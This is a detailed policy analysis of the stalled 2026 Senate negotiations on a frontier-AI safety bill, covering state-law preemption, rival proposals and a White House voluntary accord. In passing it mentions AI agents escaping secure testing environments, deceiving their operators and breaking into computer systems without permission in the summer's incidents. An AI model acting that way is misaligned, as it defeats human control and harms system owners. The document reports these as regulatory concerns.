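Congress can write a national standard as a floor, a federal minimum that states can exceed, or as a ceiling, which states cannot exceed. Most large AI developers wanted a ceiling, because they release the same model in all 50 states and the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Google and OpenAI supported taking AI regulation away from the states in 2025 (Reuters, *Debate over future of US AI regulation hinges on broadband funding*, 2025), but Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US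 to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

Many Democrats had a similar condition. Cantwell, for instance, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. This makes negotiation difficult because each side's demands lead the other to ask for more. Democrats who accept preemption give up existing state laws and any stricter ones states might pass later, so the federal rule has to be strong enough to make up for both. But a stronger rule is harder for Republicans to vote for and costs companies more, so they want more in return, such as preemption that covers more laws or lasts longer. Democrats are then giving up more, so they ask for an even stronger rule.

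This doesn't make a deal impossible, because the two sides might care about different state laws. If developers mostly wanted relief from rules on frontier models, and Democrats mostly wanted to protect state laws on children and discrimination, both could gain from a deal that overrode only the frontier-model rules.

### The state laws at stake

Three states had passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the laws as largely alike, with "substantially identical" transparency sections.

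| State law | Status in September 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January | Publish a safety framework and model cards; report critical safety incidents |
| New York: RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with some power for the state's financial regulator to write detailed rules |
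| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Not yet in force when Bullock wrote, in early summer | Much the same, plus independent audits |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A model card accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, limits and safety test results. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

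California's law was probably the only one of the three in force when the talks stalled, and it required little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complied by publishing a bare, general framework. The state had no realistic way to make it publish more. The Illinois audits also had a weakness, because the companies would choose and pay their own auditors and the state had no explicit power to write rules for them.

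On paper, then, Democrats would have given up fairly modest laws in exchange for the Senate draft's duty of care, government audits and power to block a release. Bullock describes no blocking power in any of the three state laws. The companies' complaint about conflicting state rules was also weaker here than elsewhere, because the three states had copied so much from one another. California, for example, gives a company 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows 72 hours, but a company can meet both deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours.

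Both sides had more at stake in the laws that states had not yet written. Bullock argues that the three laws were meant as a foundation, and that states would pass stricter ones as AI models became more dangerous. Developers could foresee this too, which gave them a reason to want Congress to limit state laws before 2027. It is hard to agree on a fair trade for laws that do not exist yet, particularly when the technology is changing so fast.

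### The fights of 2025

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried twice to restrict state AI laws without putting much in their place. Cruz led both efforts in the Senate.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans put in President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate could pass this budget bill by simple majority, so they didn't need Democratic votes. Cruz's initial version required states to comply with a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the measure, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate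 Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium partly because it threatened state laws protecting children and consumers' privacy. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses.

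States could use the exceptions only if they showed that their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios (2025) reported. Almost any law that makes a company change its product burdens the product in some way, so companies could have challenged one child safety law after another and left judges to decide how much burden was too much. Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, saying in a statement quoted by CFO Dive that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most."

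Blackburn then approached Cantwell about a bipartisan amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to Cantwell's office. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reports that Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey joined them as sponsors. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it, so Cruz and Thune both voted to remove the moratorium.

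That count exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Privacy Daily counted at least four Republicans against the moratorium by Monday night: Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections were enough to defeat it, and the other Republicans had little reason to vote for an unpopular measure that was about to lose. Still, the moratorium failed when it needed only a simple majority, and a separate bill in 2026 would need 60 votes.

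Cruz kept trying to override state AI laws. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* called him the main driver of the moratorium and reported threats to bring it back. In late 2025, he and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise worked with the White House on another preemption proposal, which unnamed sources described as "a long shot" and "dead," according to GigaLaw's *White House Plan to Block States' AI Laws Called Likely to Fail* (2025). Scalise wanted to attach preemption to the annual defense authorization bill but conceded in early December that this was not the "best place" for it. Thune called the measure "controversial," according to The Hill, as cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

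Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed both 2025 defeats on the lack of a meaningful federal standard. Child safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders had all opposed preemption, and Transformer argued that this coalition would keep winning as long as preemption's supporters offered little or no regulation in return. If that's right, the 2025 defeats are a poor guide to the prospects of a 2026 bill that did offer regulation. The coalition could split over a real federal rule, since its members wanted very different things from AI policy.

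On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing an executive order. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was supposed to leave state child safety laws in place. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so California's law still took effect three weeks later.

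The order probably made it harder to win Democratic support for the Senate bargain. The 2026 draft would have removed some state enforcement and relied on the commerce secretary to use new federal powers. Trump had just told the Commerce Department to find state AI laws to challenge, and Bullock writes that the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Even Democrats who liked every duty in the draft could doubt that anyone would enforce those duties before 2029.

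### The House tries a trade

In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of their House bill, the Great American AI Act. Two other Democrats and two other Republicans joined them in the release. Unlike both 2025 attempts, the draft offered a substantial set of federal rules in exchange for preemption.

The safety rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that these companies would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors to check them twice a year. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis and authorize $100 million a year for it.

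In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still enforce laws on how people use or deploy models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. It also listed other state laws the bill would block, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

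The reaction was mostly about preemption. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had begun running ads in Massachusetts against Trahan's position before the draft was released. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did not justify taking power from the states. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime." The sponsors therefore faced pressure both to strengthen the federal rules and to weaken them.

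Bullock's assessment is the most useful for understanding the Senate talks, because Bullock badly wanted federal legislation and thought the House draft's safety rules were the best yet proposed. One reason was that the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations under the draft. For example, it could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks to deal with companies that publish almost nothing. It could also license auditors and revoke their licenses. Bullock also thought the federal government needed to start building expertise early, since it could not do so in the middle of an emergency.

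Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Bullock objected to the words "specifically regulating." No earlier preemption law had used this phrase, so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. Bullock expected them to look at what a state law does in practice, and cited a 2012 Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses. Federal law stopped California from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so the state had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The court struck down the ban because, in practice, it regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

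The same reasoning could apply to AI. Idaho's child safety law for chatbots is written to regulate the companies that operate them. But if a company can obey it only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development, in which case the House bill would override it. Bullock was more certain that the bill would override parts of a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and a Colorado law on automated decisions. The draft had no child safety rules to replace any of these.

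Bullock worried more about the laws that preemption would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a decent framework from 2026 might stay in place long after it was out of date. The three-year limit partly addresses this, because states would get their power back unless Congress renewed the preemption. But three years is a long time in AI, and companies used to a single national rule would lobby hard to keep it.

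Bullock also said the bill would have been "a very reasonable compromise" if it had clearly overridden only the three frontier safety laws and replaced them with stronger federal versions. Bullock thought most AI safety advocates would then have supported the bill or stayed neutral.

The House bill did not lead to a wider agreement. A few days after its release, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the bill was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. The White House was working with Blackburn, an unlikely partner, on a package that combined preemption with child safety rules and protections for creators. A spokesperson for Blackburn said the package was not "blanket pre-emption." By mid-September Obernolte and Trahan had formally introduced their bill, still with a three-year preemption, which Roll Call reported was still unpopular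 with some safety advocates and certain Democrats. Yet Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

### Preemption in the Senate draft

The evidence that the Senate draft contained preemption is fairly good. Rozen's first report, on September 11, cited two Senate aides, and the second, on September 14, cited a Senate aide and a different lobbyist. But the sources described the preemption in broad terms, and Rozen did not report how long it would last, whether it would cover future state laws, or whether states could help enforce the federal rule.

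The second report added that the restriction on states was in the "part of the measure involving federal courts," the same part that would let a company challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators may have wanted federal judges to settle all disputes about the most dangerous models, without a separate set of state cases. Rozen did not explain the connection.

The Senate draft's preemption looks narrower than the House bill's. The House bill would override state laws on AI development whatever harm they addressed, while the Senate draft would override them only for certain risks, such as someone using a model to design a biological weapon. A state law on chatbots and children would probably have stayed in force. This is close to the trade Bullock had recommended, so the senators may have learned from the reaction to the House bill.

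A narrow override might give companies very little. California's law requires one safety framework covering weapons, certain cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. If Congress overrode only the biological and nuclear parts, a developer would still have to write a framework for California and report incidents there. It would have accepted a federal duty of care, audits and a blocking power in exchange for leaving biological and nuclear risks out of that framework.

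Adding risks to the list would have solved that problem for companies but created another for Democrats. For example, if Klobuchar had gotten cyberattacks added to a list used by both the duty of care and the preemption clause, developers would have had a federal duty to guard against them, but California could no longer have enforced its own rules on cyberattacks. The senators could have written separate lists, but Democrats would then have wanted a long list of duties and a short list of overridden laws, and the companies would have wanted the reverse.

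Cruz may also have hoped for a better offer. In the spring, Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described preemption as a top priority for both Cruz and Trump. Over the summer, Duball relayed a Politico report that Cruz was wary of the Blackburn package's chances in the Senate, and a later Punchbowl report that he would back it. If Cruz thought that package could deliver broader preemption, he had less reason to make concessions to Klobuchar for a narrow version. But the package would also have needed 60 votes, which was a good reason to keep talking to Klobuchar.

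On September 16, while the talks were still going on, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders signed by organizations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Encode AI. The signers asked for a strong federal floor that preserved the states' right to go further, and warned against trading strong state laws "for weaker federal standards." Although the warning leaves room for a trade if the federal standards are stronger, the request for a floor does not. Safety advocates were therefore probably less open to a narrow trade than Bullock had predicted, at least in public, where groups have a reason to ask for more than they expect to get.

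None of this shows that preemption stopped the talks. Rozen reported that it was under negotiation, along with everything else in the draft, and did not single it out as a sticking point. Both of those reports came about two weeks before the standstill. When Cruz blamed the lack of "bipartisan agreement," he could have been referring to preemption, but equally to the blocking power or the duty of care. Gold wrote of disagreements over "how far to go," which sounds more like a dispute about the strength of the federal rules. Stan described the fight as being over safety testing. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's August list of unsettled issues did not include preemption.

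Preemption's role in the stall is therefore inferred from earlier fights, which differed in an important way because Republicans had offered almost nothing in return. Klobuchar was still negotiating over a draft that restricted the states in mid-September, so she had apparently not ruled out preemption. The inference is stronger for the Democrats whose support she would have needed. They had to judge whether the federal rules were worth losing the state laws, and they could not do that until the senators had settled how strong those rules would be. Leaving the blocking power unsettled would have left preemption unsettled too, even if all three senators agreed on it in principle.

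## Why did other senators press for a stronger bill?

The senators who wanted a stronger law differed from the three negotiators mainly over who should decide what counts as safe. Under the draft's duty of care, as Rozen described it, a developer would choose its own precautions, and the commerce secretary could then ask for proof that they were reasonable. Maria Cantwell and Mark Warner wanted a federal body to write the standards in advance and someone outside the company to get access to a model before its release. They had no published draft to criticize, so this comparison relies on their own proposals and Rozen's reporting.

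Advocacy groups were asking for much the same thing. In a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they urged the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies," set binding standards and to require independent audits. They called this the minimum they expected from a federal law. A Democrat who voted for a looser duty of care would have had to defend that vote to groups such as Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

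### What Cantwell wanted

Cantwell was open to a federal AI law. In March 2026, she responded to a White House policy framework by saying she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works." AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) treated her statement as the first credible sign that bipartisan negotiations were possible. It also noted that she had been the Democrats' lead negotiator during both Republican attempts at preemption in 2025.

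Six months later, Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating without her. Roll Call reported on September 15 that she had given feedback on the bill in the past but was not part of the talks "at present." It did not explain why. One plausible reason is that Thune and Klobuchar already had their 2023 bill to build on. Another is that a senator who openly opposed a light-touch approach would have made it harder to keep Cruz in the talks.

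Her demands had grown by September. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have written CAISI into law and directed it to develop voluntary testing standards. Gold reported that her September 9 post on X was welcoming but also raised concerns. In a floor speech on September 15 she urged colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants," and called for strong federal standards and "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people."

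She set out what she meant on October 7. Her framework came eight days after news of the standstill, so it cannot have caused the stall, but it is the fullest account of what she would have asked for. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to cover:

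- cyberattacks carried out with AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control
- AI systems that improve themselves, and agents that escape secure testing environments

Cruz's public description of his own bill covered only part of the second item.

Cantwell's framework differed most from the senators' draft in whether companies could release models by default. According to Rozen, the draft let a company release its model unless the government stepped in to stop it, so a slow or understaffed government would let models through. Cantwell's framework barred a company from releasing a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards, so a shortage of auditors would delay releases.

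Testing would continue after that, by both government and outside experts. This gave private testers a larger role than Cantwell's earlier position, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide said national security experts might test whether a model can help design a weapon, while an outside firm might test whether agents deceive their operators.

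Companies would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would have separate standards. The framework also covered children, worker training and AI used in important decisions about people.

The framework was a set of principles with no legislative text, so it was much easier to make demanding than a bill would have been. It also left out some of the hardest parts. The aide said enforcement "will have to come out during discussions" and could include civil or criminal penalties depending on the violation. So Cantwell had not settled how the government would make companies comply either, and she had not had to negotiate this with Cruz.

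None of her six headline principles mentioned state laws. Critics who favored a national rule saw this as a serious gap. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry only if it overrode state rules. Cruz had taken a similar position on the Senate floor a week before the framework came out.

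### What Cruz could and could not do without her

The Senate Commerce Committee had 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats, so Cruz needed no Democratic votes there if Republicans voted together. The roster in the committee's *Senate Hearing 119-284* (2026) lists all three negotiators as members.

Klobuchar's vote would have let Cruz lose one Republican in committee and still win 15 to 13. Without it, one Republican defection would have produced a 14–14 tie, and the bill would have failed. Cantwell could offer amendments and argue against the bill, but she could not have stopped it in committee.

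The vote count was much worse for Cruz on the Senate floor. With 53 Republicans, he needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60, as AI & Tech Brief had also reported in March. Klobuchar would be one, leaving six more if every Republican voted yes, which was unlikely. If the four Republicans who came out against the 2025 moratorium had also opposed this bill, the sponsors would have needed ten Democrats besides Klobuchar. Those four might have preferred a bill with real safety rules, but such rules could have lost the votes of other Republicans.

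Cantwell's influence on other Democrats mattered more than her own vote. The bill could have reached 60 votes even if she and up to 39 other members of the Democratic caucus had voted no. But most senators do not specialize in AI, and many look to their party's senior member on the relevant committee, in this case Cantwell, before deciding how to vote on a technical bill. She had also helped lead the effort that removed the moratorium in 2025, so Democrats who cared about state laws had a reason to trust her on this bill.

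There was never a vote, so it is unknown how many senators would have followed her. But her opposition could have made a markup look pointless to Cruz even though he had the votes to win it. If 12 of the committee's 13 Democrats had voted no, Thune would have had little reason to give the bill floor time. This supports the broader reading of Cruz's comment to Everett and Gold about lacking "bipartisan agreement," which is that he may have needed much more than Klobuchar's support.

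### Warner's AI Safety Board

A few hours after Everett and Gold reported the standstill on September 29, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a stronger bill immediately, and Cruz objected. Belmore gives the bill's name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

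The 45 days of access would have addressed one weakness in the senators' draft, which was that the government might not learn of a dangerous model in time. In the earlier hypothetical case, Warner's board would already have had access to the model for 24 days when three weeks remained before release. But access alone does not stop a release, so much would still have depended on what the board could do if the model failed its standards.

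Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, co-sponsored the bill, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke in support of it. AI companies were approaching what Schatz called "the biggest IPOs in human history," and he doubted that they would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their value. Both men were members of Cruz's committee, so at least two of its Democrats besides Cantwell publicly wanted mandatory standards.

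Warner told the Senate that his request was "as pared down as possible." It covered fewer subjects than his July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, but required more of companies. The July bill would have created a public registry of models, a testing facility at the National Security Agency (NSA) and several databases, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But it gave the NSA only 21 days with a model before release, and Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described its incident reporting as voluntary. The September bill more than doubled that period and made reporting compulsory.

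The request was very unlikely to succeed, because the bill didn't yet have a number and the senators Roll Call named as supporting it were all Democrats. But it could make a Republican object in public five weeks before an election in which, Axios reported, Warner had made AI a defining issue. Warner may still have been sincere about the bill, but the failed request is poor evidence of how much support a stronger bill had.

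Cruz's objection is more informative because he gave reasons. He argued that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges." He insisted that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws." He also warned about losing a race with China and said that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner."

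On the floor, Cruz favored judges over the department, which fits his record and is the best public evidence of where he stood on the blocking power. Rozen had reported that the draft would give courts a role, but did not identify who wanted it. Cruz was talking about Warner's bill, however, and did not say that Klobuchar disagreed with him. She may have already accepted a role for courts, in which case the remaining dispute was about which side would have to go to court.

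Cruz's comment on state laws also points to preemption. If he meant "must" as a condition for any federal standard, Klobuchar could not have won his support by dropping preemption and accepting weaker federal rules.

Cruz's complaint about haste and secrecy was partly fair. Unanimous consent would have skipped the committee, amendments and a recorded vote on a bill that had only just appeared. But Cruz had spent September negotiating an unpublished text without his committee's senior Democrat, so he was poorly placed to criticize secrecy. He told the Senate he was still working on the catastrophic risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar, which suggests he thought the talks were stuck but not over.

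### The other bills in the Senate

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had the most developed rival proposal. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a program for testing the most advanced models for dangerous behavior. Companies would have to take part, and those that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

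That bill was built around the Energy Department, yet the Senate had referred it to Cruz's Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before Warner's request. This somewhat weakens the idea that committee jurisdiction kept the national laboratories out of the three senators' draft.

John Kennedy's kill switch bill would require much less than the other proposals, which is probably why he thought it could pass. A shutdown mechanism might have helped with the summer's runaway agents, but only after someone noticed what they were doing. It would do little about a person quietly asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

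Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that Sanders was to host a briefing with AI researchers on September 16, the day Kennedy planned to bring up the kill switch bill. The three negotiators were arguing about when the government could stop a particular dangerous model. Sanders's ban would go well beyond that by ruling out a whole class of models before anyone had built one.

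These bills could have hurt the talks by drawing away senators' support, but there is little sign that they did. Roll Call's survey of the options on September 15 found that no bill seemed to have a critical mass behind it, so the rival bills had not gathered many supporters. Stanciuc relayed a similar finding from the Associated Press, which had asked people in both parties. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that any AI bill would pass. He listed other unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

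Hawley stood out because he was a Republican asking for more regulation. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it." On the day of Warner's request, he argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing before release, on national security grounds. His support could have helped Klobuchar argue that a stronger bill would gain at least one Republican vote, but adding mandatory tests to win him could equally have driven away two colleagues who disliked them.

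The rival sponsors put some pressure on the negotiators. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in the letter Solender obtained that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," and Warner got Cruz to explain himself on the Senate floor. But such pressure works best on people who are unwilling to act, and Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune all said they wanted a bill. Urging them to move faster could not help them decide how much power to give the commerce secretary.

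### The case for settling for less

Supporters of the three senators' approach could reasonably reply that a narrow law would do more good than a stronger bill that failed to pass. If Gold's sources were right that no other bill had a chance of passing before 2027, senators who compared the draft with Cantwell's framework were comparing it with a proposal that might not become law for years.

Even a modest law would have ended the government's reliance on voluntary testing. Once the new system was running, a later Congress could have expanded it to cover cyberattacks or require an audit.

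Another argument concerned timing. Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and Solender noted that Congress's recent run of large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, followed the January 6 attack and the pandemic. The agent break-ins and the warnings from AI researchers were the closest AI policy had come to such a moment, and using it to pursue bills that could not reach 60 votes risked wasting the opportunity.

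Preemption weakens this reply. Cruz was insisting on limits to state law, so for Democrats who wanted more, a weak bill could be worse than none. If the narrow bill had left state laws alone, they could have voted for it and kept pushing for a stronger one, with little to lose.

The narrower bill was not certain to pass either. It needed the votes of seven Democrats, whom nobody had publicly counted, and then House passage and the president's signature. Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had supported a bill based on Cantwell's framework, she would still have needed 13 Republicans. She could find individual Republicans to work with. She and Mike Rounds of South Dakota jointly urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. But voting to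 hold back a company's product until it passes an audit is a much bigger step than signing a letter to the White House.

Roll Call pointed out that Cantwell might return as chair if Democrats won the Senate in November. She could then have chosen the text and scheduled the markup, as Cruz could in September. But under the 60-vote rule, any realistic Democratic majority would still have needed Republican votes. Democrats who held out for a stronger bill were therefore betting that more Republicans would come to want one, perhaps because of another serious incident.

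## What did Trump and Republican leaders do to the bill's chances?

Gold's sources had hoped that the three senators would introduce their bill the week the Senate returned from recess. On Monday, September 14, the day it returned, President Trump attacked the idea of regulating AI. In a series of posts on Truth Social, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX." He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

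### Trump's argument

Trump thought the danger was invented, and compared it to warnings about climate change. In a post quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that the government could already deal with any company that misbehaved: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He expected AI and data centers to do more for the economy than oil or the internet had, and promised that nobody would stop them during his term.

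Trump had some evidence for his claim about existing powers. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News noted that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. So officials could apparently hold back a model without a new law. But such a ban depends on what the president thinks of the company. The Senate draft would have let companies challenge a block in federal court, so even someone who agreed with Trump about existing powers might still have wanted the bill.

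Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Cruz had suggested one explanation in 2024, when he accused AI companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Another possible explanation is that the executives were frightened. Two days before the posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that some slowing would be worth the tradeoff.

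Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had recently declared that his government would not hold AI back. Trump did not say where Xi had announced this, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

### Johnson's argument

House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar case more calmly. On CNN on September 13, he said Congress should "not smother American innovation," Solender reported. Two days later he told a press conference that the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies that wanted to slow down should do it themselves: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China."

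The three senators' draft would have let companies release models unless the government stepped in, so Johnson's argument applied to it only if blocks were frequent or slow. His argument is a reasonable objection to a moratorium, which the senators were not proposing. American law binds only companies that operate in the United States, and a long pause there could leave Chinese developers ahead.

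Johnson's two points are also in tension. He thought the United States could not slow down alone because China would overtake it. By the same logic, one company cannot easily slow down alone because its American rivals would overtake it. A company might therefore want a rule that binds all of its rivals, even if it would not accept the same limits alone. Altman went further and asked for the government's help with "international coordination," which would be one way to slow down without giving China the lead. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though he had made progress with Xi at a summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

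Johnson's position mattered because the speaker largely controls what reaches the House floor. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for six weeks. Even if the Senate had passed a bill in September, the House would not have taken it up until after the election.

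### Senate Republicans did not all follow Trump

On September 15, the day after Trump's posts, Thune, John Barrasso and Thom Tillis each took a different position. Thune still supported the bill but doubted it had traction. Barrasso, the whip responsible for counting Republican votes, did not think any AI plan was ready for a vote, given the schedule and other priorities.

Tillis disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He was retiring, so he had less to lose by contradicting the president. But he wanted the industry to write its own rules first, through "a kind of Manhattan Project," with "a consequence" for companies that broke them. Congress would then turn some of those rules into law. Letting companies write the first draft put him closer to Johnson than to Klobuchar, but unlike Johnson, he expected penalties and a role for Congress.

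None of the three told Roll Call that the bill should fail because the risk was fake. Barrasso's reasons were practical, and Tillis's were about who should go first. Republican leaders tend to blame the calendar rather than argue with a president of their own party, so they may not have given all their reasons. Still, Senate Republicans had gone against the White House on AI before. Trump's advisers had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, and in July 2025 nearly all Senate Republicans voted to remove it.

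Trump's posts probably made it harder for the bill to get the 60 votes it needed. The sponsors would have had to replace each Republican who followed Trump with another Democrat. The Democrats they had not yet won over were likely to want a stronger bill, which would have put off more Republicans.

### The September 29 accord

At the same press conference, Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The meeting took place two weeks later, on September 29. The day before, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded," since the administration still rejected sweeping AI rules.

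They had lunch with Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members, and then signed a voluntary accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signers as Trump and six executives:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
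- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Elon Musk, the founder of xAI

Each company promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and have an independent outside auditor assess whether they were working. A committee of the company's board would review the auditors' reports. The accord also covered protections against AI entering computer systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Those protections were a response to the summer's break-ins, which Cruz had left out of his public description of the Senate bill.

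The document was not legally binding. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding," The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He planned to name about 10 people to oversee the effort and said of the companies that "they're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

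| | The accord | The Senate draft, as Rozen described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to sign | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What a company has to do | Set up its own internal controls | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Who checks | An outside auditor and the company's board | Auditors sent by the commerce secretary |
| What happens if a company falls short | No legal penalty | The government could block a release, subject to the courts |

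The biggest weakness was that an auditor under the accord would check whether a company's own controls worked, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. A company with easy controls could pass while a more careful competitor failed.

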